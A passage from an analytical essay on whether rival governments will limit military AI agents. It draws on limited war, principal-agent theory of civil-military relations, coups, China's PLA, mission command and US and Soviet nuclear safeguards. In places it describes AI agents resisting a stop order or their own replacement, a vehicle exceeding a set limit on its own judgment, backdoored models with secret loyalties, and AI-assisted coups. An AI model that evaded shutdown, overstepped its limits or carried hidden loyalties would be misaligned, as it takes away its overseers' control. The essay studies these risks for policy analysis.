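One case cannot prove that the limits prevented a world war. The limits also did not bring a quick settlement, since talks began in July 1951 and the fighting lasted until July 1953. Truman's record is mixed too, because he had enlarged his aims when the war was going well. He wanted to be able to change the limits himself and objected when a general did so without his approval.

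### Forces that stop on order

Schelling pointed out that a threat must come with an assurance. "Stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. A government that cannot make its own forces stop cannot give that assurance.

Suppose, for example, that Red would lose 30 by accepting Blue's terms and 50 by fighting on. If Red trusts Blue to stop, it accepts. But suppose Blue's agents obey an order to stop only with probability *q*, and if they fail to stop, Red suffers the full 50 on top of the 30 it has already given up. Red's average loss from accepting is then 30 + (1 − *q*) × 50, which is less than 50 only if *q* is above 60%. If the agents stop half the time, Blue would have to threaten more than 60 in damage to get the same terms, and if they never stop, no amount of damage would be enough.

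A state can be reluctant to stop fighting and still be able to stop. Red has a reason to make concessions to a reluctant enemy, but little reason to make them to one whose weapons will go on attacking regardless. This is a reply to critics who might say that eagerness for peace is a weakness. They could cite Clausewitz, who expects a peace to favor the side with the weaker motive for making it, in the translation of *On War* at the Marxists Internet Archive. They could also cite Schelling himself, who saw uses for threats that leave something to chance.

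For AI agents, this argument applies most directly to recall. An agent has to receive the order to stop, recognize it as genuine and obey it, and in a war the enemy may be jamming the radio. Missions that expire make recall less dependent on communication. If every agent's orders lapse at 6 p.m. unless headquarters renews them, a government can offer a ceasefire from 6 p.m. without reaching each machine. Limits on area also matter, because both sides have to be able to see the lines between them. For example, one side can see whether the other's drones turn back at a river day after day.

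The argument gives less direct support to narrow goals. In principle, an agent could seek every advantage it can find and still stop as soon as it receives the order. But Soares's work on recall suggests that an agent built to maximize such a goal would have a reason to avoid receiving the order.

### Unconditional surrender

At Casablanca in January 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only the unconditional surrender of Germany, Italy and Japan. They did not plan to leave Hitler in power in exchange for territory. They bombed whole cities, and because they intended to fight until the Axis surrendered, the ability to stop earlier had little value to them.

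The Allies wanted nearly everything from Japan in World War II, but they still needed forces that would stop when Japan surrendered. On August 10, 1945, when Japan offered to surrender if it could keep its emperor, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express authority. Japan accepted the Allied terms four days later, and the war ended with the emperor still on his throne.

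Some aims have no such end point. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, President George W. Bush said that the war on terror would not end until every terrorist group of global reach had been defeated. No enemy government could surrender on behalf of all those groups, and new ones could always form. A government fighting such a war might see little wrong with an agent that never finishes. A government about to be conquered might also see little wrong with one, because it has nothing left to hold back for bargaining. Limited-war theory applies best to rivals who can destroy each other and know it, such as the United States and China.

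### "No stupid rules of engagement"

Political leaders sometimes promise to loosen the limits on their forces. On September 30, 2025, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, told hundreds of generals and admirals that the United States does not fight with "stupid rules of engagement" (transcript in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Hegseth's Speech to Generals and Admirals*). He promised "just common sense, maximum lethality, and authority for warfighters" in place of "politically correct and overbearing" rules. He announced ten directives in the speech but did not connect any of them to the rules of engagement.

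Hegseth returned to the theme on March 2, 2026, two days after the United States went to war with Iran. According to the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, he described an air campaign with "maximum authorities" and "No stupid rules of engagement". *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) objects that rules of engagement are a formal system for tying the use of force to strategy, law and the management of escalation.

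In both speeches Hegseth wanted looser rules and limited aims. In 2025 he praised the Gulf War of 1991 as "a limited mission with overwhelming force and a clear end state". In 2026 he called the mission in Iran "laser-focused" on destroying Iran's missiles, missile production, navy and other security infrastructure, and on making sure it never had nuclear weapons. The speeches are evidence against the idea that governments always want tight limits on means and authority. But Hegseth didn't ask for war without an end point in either speech, and the speeches don't show what the orders allowed.

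Still, stated aims can be less limited than they sound. A state can finish sinking another country's navy, but the task of keeping that country from ever having nuclear weapons has no end point. The U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (2026) reported that the operation had defined goals and no timeline. Hegseth declared victory within weeks, but The Straits Times' *‘No beardos, No weirdos, No wimps’* (2026) found that the war was still going on after seven months and that Iran could still use missiles and drones.

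Whether his remedy for bad rules works also depends on who follows them. With fewer written rules, a sergeant still has training, a sense of what the war is about and a fear of court-martial, while an AI agent has whatever judgment its developers managed to train into it. A government could therefore loosen the rules for its soldiers while keeping strict rules for its AI agents.

### A limited aim in the hands of a maximizing agent

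A government can want a limited result and still give its agent an instruction without limits. Suppose Blue wants Red to leave a disputed island and is ready to settle the rest by negotiation. Blue's staff tells a planning agent to find the campaign most likely to make Red leave by Friday. Sinking one more ship would make that slightly more likely, and so would cutting the power to Red's capital. Like the agent holding the bridge until noon, this agent can always find another action that makes success more likely.

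MacArthur's argument had the same structure. He said he hated war, and he wanted to "apply every available means to bring it to a swift end". His dispute with Truman was largely about which means to use and where to fight, and wanting a quick peace did not settle it.

Armies rely on officers to pass a war's political limits down to the people fighting it. In *What Discord Follows*, Cohn, Margulies and Robinson (2019) discuss an example from General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff. An officer is ordered to seize Hill 101 to destroy the enemy, but finds the enemy on Hill 102. Milley wanted the officer to go after the enemy there, because that serves the purpose of the order. Cohn and her coauthors accept that officers may depart from the letter of an order in this way on the battlefield, but argue that this freedom does not extend to the war's political aims, which elected leaders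 set.

If Hill 102 lies across the Yalu, a well-trained officer would at least ask before attacking it, but an agent that knows only the purpose, "destroy the enemy", has no reason to. Some language models never back down in simulated crises, which is another reason not to assume that an agent will infer such limits by itself. In *Towards a Concept of Good Civilian Guidance*, published in War on the Rocks, defense policy scholars Alice Hunt Friend and Mara Karlin write that civilian leaders should tell their armed forces the goals in order of priority, the resources and risks the leaders will accept, and how they choose to constrain themselves. An agent would need all of that in its orders, including any ban on crossing the Yalu.

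## The argument from rulers' fear of agents they cannot control

A ban on crossing the Yalu protects a government only if its forces obey the ban. Political scientists have long studied how governments get armed forces to obey, and they treat it as a principal-agent problem. Their work suggests that rulers have a selfish reason to limit AI agents, since a force that escapes their control can threaten them as well as the enemy.

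### Working and shirking

The political scientist Peter Feaver developed an "agency theory" of civil-military relations in *Armed Servants* (2003). In this theory, soldiers "work" when they diligently do what civilian leaders want and "shirk" when they don't. *Agency Theory*, an article that applies Feaver's ideas to African states, explains that an army can pursue its own goals vigorously and still be shirking if civilians want something else. *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) treats MacArthur's defiance of Truman as shirking.

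Feaver thinks civilians want the army to protect them from enemies, but also want to keep making the decisions. An army that wins by ignoring their orders protects them but takes those decisions away. He says that civilians in a democracy "have the right to be wrong".

Whether soldiers obey depends on whether they expect civilians to catch and punish them. Suppose a general gains 10 by ignoring an order and would lose 40 if punished. If he sees a 50% chance that the president will find out and a 60% chance that she will then dare to punish him, his expected punishment is 12, so he obeys. If he becomes a national hero and the chance that she will dare falls to 40%, his expected punishment is 8, and he ignores the order.

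Civilians can monitor soldiers by screening the officers they promote, sending auditors, and relying on journalists to report problems. They can also delegate less, for example by writing rules of engagement. Punishments range from budget cuts and forced retirement to courts-martial and, in Stalin's case, mass executions.

Much of the monitoring would work on AI agents, and some of it might work better, because software can record every step it takes and a test of one copy reveals something about the others. Punishing an agent is harder. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, writes that a commander can pull a failing agent from a mission, but that the agent "has no career to end". He concludes that the burden falls on the commander who fielded it. If an agent loses nothing by being punished, even perfect monitoring will not deter it, and monitoring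 helps only if someone can step in quickly enough. Developers can train an agent to obey, but that is more like educating an officer than punishing one. A government that cannot threaten its agents has more reason to restrict what they are able to do.

### Ability and control

Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl (2020) describe a related difficulty in *Competence versus Control*. A ruler needs helpers with abilities the ruler lacks, such as expertise or fighting power. The same abilities make the helpers hard to control, because the ruler can't easily judge their work or replace them. Tight control makes them safer but stops them from developing and using their abilities, so the ruler has to give up some competence or some control.

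This tradeoff doesn't apply equally to all machines. Engineers can make a radar-hunting munition much better at recognizing radars without making it harder to control, because it can't do anything else. But the ability that lets a general-purpose planning agent find a new supply route when the enemy blocks a road could also help it get around a restriction. If the staff using it must approve every step, they lose much of the speed and inventiveness they wanted from it.

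### Armies that can overthrow their rulers

A ruler's most dangerous agent is his army, because an army strong enough to protect him is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a finding that coups caused more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

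They argue, however, that a strong foreign enemy can make an army more loyal. In their model, a general decides whether to attempt a coup, and whoever holds power afterwards must face the enemy. Suppose the general's army is four times as strong as the ruler's own defenses. Each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the combined strength, so a coup succeeds 80% of the time. The general values ruling the country at 1, his present position at 0.5 and defeat at 0, and a coup costs him 0.1. With the ruler's defenses counted as 1, his average results are:

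| The general's choice | Enemy of strength 1 | Enemy of strength 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay loyal | 0.40 | 0.125 |
| Attempt a coup | 0.54 | 0.10 |

The general rebels only when the enemy is weak, because a strong invader would probably take his new throne. The danger arises when the ruler misjudges the threat. If the ruler arms the general against an enemy of strength 12, and the general knows that its real strength is 1, the general rebels. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that uncertainty about threats, rather than the threats themselves, makes coups more likely.

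So a government with a dangerous rival may have less to fear from strong generals than the dilemma suggests, but this argument applies less well to AI agents. The general stays loyal because he would suffer if the enemy won, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal might have no stake in who governs the country.

Rulers who fear coups often choose officers from their own ethnic group, build rival forces and restrict what commanders may do. Saddam Hussein recruited heavily from Iraq's Sunni Arab minority. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Talmadge argues that such measures badly weakened Iraq early in its war with Iran, and that its army fought much better after Saddam relaxed some of them late in the war. McMahon and Slantchev doubt that rulers prefer incompetent officers, since a ruler could hire able ones and give them fewer resources. But in their model, too, rulers sometimes give up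 some fighting power to secure loyalty. This research is good evidence that rulers do not always seek every military advantage, though it concerns human officers who might want the ruler's job.

An army can also betray a ruler by doing nothing during an uprising. Paine (2022) argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime and so have little reason to save the ruler.

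### The Chinese Communist Party and its army

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party, and political officers share authority with commanders throughout its ranks. Even so, senior commanders at first opposed intervening in the 1989 protests around Tiananmen Square, and weeks of resistance inside the PLA preceded the decision to use lethal force against the protesters, according to CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*.

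Xi Jinping, the party's leader, demands "absolute" loyalty from the army. Deccan Herald's *How China’s leader lost faith in his generals* says he revived the indoctrination, vetting and monitoring of officers. He has also purged many of them. By August 2026, the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, had only two of its seven members left, Xi and a career discipline inspector. China Leadership Monitor reports that the purges left key posts vacant or in the hands of less experienced officers, and that the party has still not secured absolute leadership of the army.

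A leader like this might refuse to trust AI agents, or might prefer them to his officers. A much-discussed version of the second prediction comes from CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, which says that China's leaders may use AI decision-support systems to make up for officers they consider weak and do not fully trust. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* also suggests that continued corruption among senior officers could lead China's leaders to seek AI-enabled command as a way around disloyalty.

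The PLA's official newspaper takes a different position. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles and found 45 from 2018 and 153 from 2025 stating that a human commander must have the last word when forces use AI. The newspaper's coverage of AI also grew quickly, but the share of it made up by these articles still rose from just under 5% to about 6%. The usual justification is that only a human can bear responsibility for war. Articles that give operational reasons outnumber those that appeal to party control by more than 20 to one.

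Lim used keywords rather than reading every article closely. The newspaper publishes nothing without official authorization, so the counts show what the institution is willing to endorse, and Xi could overrule the institution. The counts also concern who makes decisions, not how broad a goal a commander might give a machine.

Replacing distrusted officers with AI may not work, because a ruler's efforts to control his officers can make the AI less competent. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and that their false reports then become data for the AI. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) likewise describes subordinates filtering intelligence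 to suit their leaders. Systems that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines, are less affected by false reports.

Chinese writers either disagree about how serious the risks of military AI are or discuss them in different publications. *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-related publications and found little discussion of uncontrolled AI agency, political instability or escalation. But CSET's *Could AI lead to the escalation of conflict?* describes a review of over 50 Chinese academic articles in which many defense experts worried about rapid, uncontrollable escalation. Both reviews cover published articles, so neither can show what Xi thinks.

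### Mission command

Armed forces have had to delegate to capable subordinates since battles became too large for one person to direct. Mission command, the modern doctrine for this delegation, grew out of the Prussian army's *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) explains the doctrine, drawing mainly on Australia's version.

The commander first issues a statement of intent, giving the operation's purpose, its method in outline and its end state, the situation that should exist when it is over. The commander then orders subordinates to achieve particular results, sets constraints and says how much risk to accept, but leaves most of the method to them. If the plan breaks down, subordinates have a duty to use "disciplined initiative", acting on their own judgment to reach the end state while staying within the intent.

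A captain under mission command therefore has wide authority over how to pursue a limited goal. She may choose her own route to a village and change it under fire, but she may not decide to conquer the next province. Her commander can give her this freedom because they share training and experience, and because she is accountable for what she does. Even armies that claim to follow this doctrine differ considerably in how far they practice it.

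Hepworth and colleagues ask which parts of mission command a machine could manage. They think a machine can handle risk but cannot take part in mutual trust, and that its grasp of intent depends on the situation. They still propose that commanders direct autonomous systems by intent, and illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to surgery.

The commander chooses a partly hidden route, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey. When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down. This adds 2 to 3%, so it just informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once contact returns.

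Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should, and a good sergeant would probably have done the same. But the vehicle also used its own judgment to exceed a limit because its radio had failed. That is harmless when the limit is a few minutes' delay. If the limit were a border, the commander would want the vehicle to stop. Mission command works for AI agents only if commanders can specify which limits an agent may exceed and which are absolute.

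### Treating agents as subordinates

Nichols wants the US military to stop describing AI agents as tools and start commanding them as subordinates. The June 2026 presidential memorandum on autonomous weapons called for systems that "respect the chain of command", and Nichols argues that respect requires the ability to break a rule. Nichols proposes giving about half a dozen officers a unit of agents each for a year. Each unit would have ten humans, including a lawyer and a technical certifying officer. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. Their orders would set conditions for aborting a mission and thresholds for escalation.

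Nichols has practiced at home with a group of agents that buy underpriced computer hardware before speculators can. This task has no obvious end point, since there will always be another bargain. A small budget, restricted tools and kill switches keep it safe. The example suggests that an officer may accept an open-ended goal when the other limits are tight and failure would do little harm. Nichols concedes that the experience doesn't carry over to combat, where people could die.

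Davidovic is much more skeptical. An agent built on a language model decides when it has enough information and when to ask a human, so the initiative moves from the officer to the machine. Even if programmers write a rule such as "ask if the delay exceeds 5%", the model may have to interpret it. Davidovic thinks that keeping a human to approve the final strike doesn't solve this. An officer who sees only the evidence an agent selected is in a similar position to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police withheld his alibi. The prosecutor made the decision, but what the police did explains it.

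Human subordinates interpret their orders too. *Principled Agents* (2017) argues that each of the four US armed services interprets ambiguous policy through its own culture. But a defense secretary can learn over the years how the Marines usually interpret orders, whereas the next version of a model may interpret the same order differently. Davidovic adds that agents process too much for people to supervise in real time, so another AI would have to supervise them. One suggested remedy is to keep some controls in ordinary code that no language model interprets.

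### Machines that do not plot

A ruler could draw the opposite conclusion from this. Officers have ambitions, relatives and consciences. They form factions, accept bribes and sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. A drone has no ambition to rule, and it would not have hesitated to fire on the protesters at Tiananmen. Ten thousand copies of one agent will not split into rival camps. For a dictator who fears his own army most, these could be better reasons to adopt AI than its performance in battle. He might accept machines that fight worse than soldiers, just as Saddam accepted officers who fought worse than others.

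*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats it as a serious risk that AI could help one person or a small group seize power. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI that can do their work would remove that obstacle. A head of state could have military AI systems built to answer only to him, then use them to stay in office illegally. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that later users don't notice. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover. The report recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to assist coups, and that no single person control a country's military AI.

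The dictator's case for machines is weaker because they could be secretly loyal to someone else. Even if his agents don't plot against him, the engineers who train and update them can. Nichols cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic deliberately trained models to have hidden behavior, which then survived safety training. A rebellious general has to persuade his colonels one at a time, and any of them may report him, whereas an engineer who hid an instruction in the software could turn every copy at once. The dictator would depend less on generals, but he would now depend on engineers, whose work he understands even less.

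### Obedience and open-ended goals

A dictator who trusts machines more than officers still wants them to obey him. He may order them to guard a ministry, clear a square or arrest a general, and each of these tasks has an end. Between tasks he wants them to wait. An agent that pursued some larger aim of its own would have the same fault he fears in his officers.

A ruler would be most tempted to make an exception for the order "keep me in power". Threats to a ruler never stop, so the goal has no end point, and an agent could always find another suspect to arrest. But the ruler may one day want to appease protesters, share power or retire in favor of his son, and the agent would then have a reason to stop him, even without any ambition of its own. Bostrom's argument about instrumental convergence implies that it would also have a reason to prevent him from replacing it. A cautious ruler could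 get most of the same protection by ordering the agent to guard him for one day and renewing the order daily.

A ruler about to lose power, or a government about to be conquered, might take the risk anyway. Otherwise, fear of a coup gives rulers a reason to keep the agents' goals narrow but remove other limits. Requiring two officials to approve the use of force, or the software to refuse illegal orders, protects the country from its ruler, so he may want agents that obey him without such requirements.

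## Nuclear weapons, which must work on order and never otherwise

The problem of controlling armed forces became most dangerous when governments gave them nuclear weapons. One officer acting alone might destroy a city, but a force that waited too long for orders could lose its weapons to a surprise attack. The nuclear states had to decide how far to trust the people holding the weapons while a rival aimed missiles at them. Their choices are some of the best evidence on whether rivalry leads states to remove limits on their own forces.

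These states faced the always/never dilemma, since their nuclear weapons had to work whenever leaders ordered their use and at no other time. A coded lock stops a rogue officer from firing a weapon, but it also stops a loyal officer whose code fails to arrive. Feaver and Geers add in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that American leaders demanded much tighter civilian control over nuclear weapons than over ordinary ones, which can make the dilemma worse.

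Feaver (1992), in *Guarding the Guardians*, distinguished two ways of running a nuclear force. Under assertive control, officers cannot fire unless political leaders unlock the weapons. Under delegative control, officers can fire on their own, and leaders rely on the officers' training and loyalty. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* adds that some states may switch from one to the other during a crisis.

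A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a lock has a 10% chance of leaving a weapon useless in a war because the code does not get through. In a year when the chance of war is 1%, the lock has a 0.1% chance of causing that failure. If the chance of an unauthorized firing without the lock is also 0.1%, and leaders consider the two failures equally bad, the lock does as much good as harm. In a crisis that raises the chance of war to 20%, the chance that the lock causes a failure rises twentyfold, to 2%. Unless the risk of unauthorized firing rises as steeply, leaders will want to hand out the codes. But Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that states whose lower-level commanders can use nuclear weapons early in a crisis risk a nuclear escalation that nobody intended, even if neither side crosses the other's red lines.

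### Locks on the warheads

By 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe, formally under American guard. A congressional team inspecting the bases found allied aircraft on the runway with allied pilots in the cockpits and working American nuclear bombs on board. At a German airfield the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked how he would stop a pilot who decided to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the tour, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

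President John F. Kennedy wondered whether such arrangements were legal. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, he stopped sending the allies weapons until the government had plans to lock them. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a "psychotic" might try to fire one.

The lock, called a permissive action link (PAL), is a coded switch inside the weapon that interrupts the arming circuits until someone enters the right number. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. The designers first called it a "prescribed action link", then chose a name that officers would find less restrictive. Officers resisted the lock because they feared that it would fail in a war or take away their independence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness.

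In May 1962, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock on a nuclear weapon might do, in order of difficulty: stop a lone psychotic, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle, and make a stolen weapon useless. He thought the available equipment would probably stop the psychotic and would certainly deter the troops. Making a stolen weapon useless would require a mechanism that destroyed the weapon when someone tampered with the lock, and nobody had built one.

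Wiesner priced five programs. The smallest, at $2.9 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert. The largest, at about $23 million, covered all the weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe, including those in American hands, and would take until August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest on June 6, 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority.

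Even this plan gave up some control to keep weapons ready. It included no lock for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for troops to use near the front line. Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the codes. Headquarters could release them to the American custodian in the field if circumstances demanded, and the weapon would then be as ready, and as loosely controlled, as it had been without a lock.

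The locks spread slowly. During the Cuban missile crisis, four months after Kennedy's order, the Jupiters in Turkey still had none, and the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission. In 1974, when two NATO allies clashed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many tactical weapons still had no PALs. Those weapons got them over the next two years, but in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had only mechanical locks. The Navy held out longest. Its missile submarines, which could fire their missiles only with the cooperation of most of the crew, got coded controls in the late 1990s.

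The locks gave the officers more freedom, which helped persuade them. In a tense period, they could move locked weapons out of their depots and scatter them without losing control of them, so that an enemy could not destroy or capture them all at once. Limits on AI agents may spread for the same reason if they let commanders use agents in places where they would not otherwise risk it.

### Eight zeros

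Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles in silos in the United States. These had a different safeguard, a panel in the underground launch center that had to unlock a missile before it would accept a launch command. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that until 1977 the unlock code was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports his explanation that the Air Force worried more about delays to a launch than about an unintended one.

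The Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 manual gave 00000000 as the normal setting of the code switches, and the launch checklist had the crew turn the enabling switch without entering any other code. The official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, describes a 1977 program to remove the code from the launch centers, so that crews would receive it only with a launch order. Whatever the digits were, crews before 1977 already had the code, so it could not have stopped them from launching without an order.

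The command's reason for the change had little to do with rogue officers. It wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant letting one of the two officers on duty sleep. Until then the main safeguard had been a rule that two people must watch each other, and a sleeping officer cannot watch anyone. (Blair writes that crews had been sleeping on duty all along.)

The Minuteman panel kept a missile from launching, whereas a PAL, the lock Kennedy wanted on warheads, keeps a warhead from arming. Popular versions of the story are therefore misleading when they suggest that the Air Force defeated Kennedy's locks by choosing a silly password. No ally or thief was likely to get into a silo in Montana, either. The zeros are better evidence of what a military command does when it can choose for itself, since Strategic Air Command chose readiness for about fifteen years.

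### Orders written in advance

Presidents also made choices that favored "always". In May 1957 Dwight Eisenhower authorized commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain cases "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president. He wrote parts of the instructions himself and wanted the commanders briefed so that they would agree on the letter and the spirit. Feaver and Geers call this practice pre-delegation and report that up to seven senior commanders held such authority at various times between his presidency and Gerald Ford's.

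Kennedy ordered the locks but also left Eisenhower's instructions in place. During the Cuban missile crisis that same year, the American general commanding NATO's forces had advance authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

With pre-delegation, a country can still fire its nuclear weapons after an enemy kills the president or cuts the telephone lines. The president can make the conditions as narrow as he likes, and can take the authority back once communications return. But an officer who has to act when nobody can reach the president needs everything required to fire, including any codes, so pre-delegation rules out a lock whose code only the president holds. Feaver and Geers point out that this would also let the officer make an unauthorized order look genuine to everyone below him.

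Officers did not always share the president's caution. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing their planes for an attack, he would hit them before they took off. The Pacific commander in Hawaii, who lost radio contact with Washington for part of almost every day, passed his authority to use nuclear weapons on to subordinates whose own links to Hawaii often failed.

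Writing the conditions was also hard. Under a plan called Furtherance, if an attack killed the president or left him missing, the response would be a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked, and only with conventional weapons. In October 1968 Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended matching the response to the attacker and answering a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. An AI agent with standing orders for when its radio fails would raise the same difficulty, because someone has to foresee the situations in which the orders will apply.

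Delegation was easiest to justify for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped missiles for shooting down bombers, which had only minutes to work and would explode mostly over the United States and Canada. Eisenhower was reluctant to delegate even the use of these, because of the danger to allies. At a meeting in 1958 he cited Clausewitz's view that war is a political act and said that "we must expect the civil authorities to seek control."

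### Perimeter

The Soviet Union kept tighter control in peacetime. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that its missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the national leadership had sent a preliminary command. Soviet engineers aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But an enemy might disable such a system by killing the leaders before they could give any order.

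The Soviet answer was Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which came into service in 1985. If the normal communication links failed, Perimeter would fire command missiles that broadcast launch orders directly to the surviving silos. Before this could happen, according to Podvig, the leadership had to send a preliminary command giving a reserve command post the authority to act. The post then had to confirm nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and establish that both the leaders and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

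Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three duty officers in a bunker under the Urals, with sensors for tremors, light and air pressure. How much freedom these officers had is unknown. RAND, an American research organization, describes an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. Such a system could still leave the final decision to an officer in the bunker.

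Soviet designers did propose removing the officers. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records a 1993 interview in which the missile engineer Viktor Surikov said that he and his staff had designed a fully automatic trigger. His institute's director and the party secretary for military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on another general's advice, and nobody built it. This account rests on notes of one man's memories, but it fits the Soviet documents that Podvig cites, which show that officials discussed switching to an automatic mode in a crisis and warning the enemy that they had done so. The idea lacked support among the leaders, and the system never operated that way.

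The case for removing humans from the launch decision seems strongest when a country's leaders are already dead, but the Soviet high command refused to do it even then. Two of Perimeter's developers told *Wired*, in an interview quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, that the system encouraged restraint, because guaranteed retaliation would calm any Soviet leader tempted to launch too early on a doubtful warning.

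A state might also automate its forces to frighten its enemies, since a human who has promised to retaliate can have second thoughts. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If they are right, the Soviet marshals gave up some bargaining power to keep a human in the decision.

### Promises about AI

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that the agreement is not binding. Donald Trump and Xi reached their own understanding in 2026. The US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 states a national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive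 human action.

According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in some form: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea. This is an easy promise to make, since some language models have not backed down in simulated nuclear crises.

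The commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is also vague. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the American version keeps a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. Its earlier study, *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), found that states had yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight. For example, an AI system that filters satellite warnings informs a decision without making it.

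Nuclear-armed states have also avoided commitments drafted by other countries. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that all nine nuclear-armed states voted against it or abstained. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned in September 2026 that AI was being integrated into nuclear systems without the safeguards to manage it.

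### What the nuclear precedent is worth

The United States fitted locks to its nuclear weapons despite its rivalry with the Soviet Union. Kennedy ordered them at one of the tensest points of the Cold War, without a treaty or waiting for the Soviets to do the same. In 1971 the United States even offered the Soviets the technology. This makes sense in the two-state game, because a rival's accident harms both sides and a state gives up little by helping to prevent one. But rivalry did delay the locks, and it led the United States to weaken them by giving crews codes in advance, letting headquarters release codes, and authorizing commanders to act alone.

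The price also mattered. The locks cost $23 million and Wiesner saw no loss of reliability, so the armed forces had to give up very little fighting power. States would find it harder to accept limits that made an AI agent noticeably worse at its job, and the nuclear record contains few examples of limits that weakened performance.

Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, uses nuclear safeguards as a model for military AI and predicts which safeguards commanders will accept. Commanders have good reason to want measures that make forces obey only genuine orders, or that stop one compromised part from subverting the rest, because these protect their own control. They tend to resist checks on the orders they give. The American case fits, since no permissive action link (PAL) restrains a president, who can order a launch without anyone's consent. The Soviet case fits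 less well, since the general secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone, according to Podvig.

The comparison with AI agents is weakest for the weapon itself, because a warhead has no goals and won't try to get around its lock. The designers of PALs had to stop thieves and rogue officers, but an AI agent might itself find a way around a restriction while pursuing its task. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, expects that enforcing prohibitions on advanced agents will be much harder than directing them toward specific tasks.

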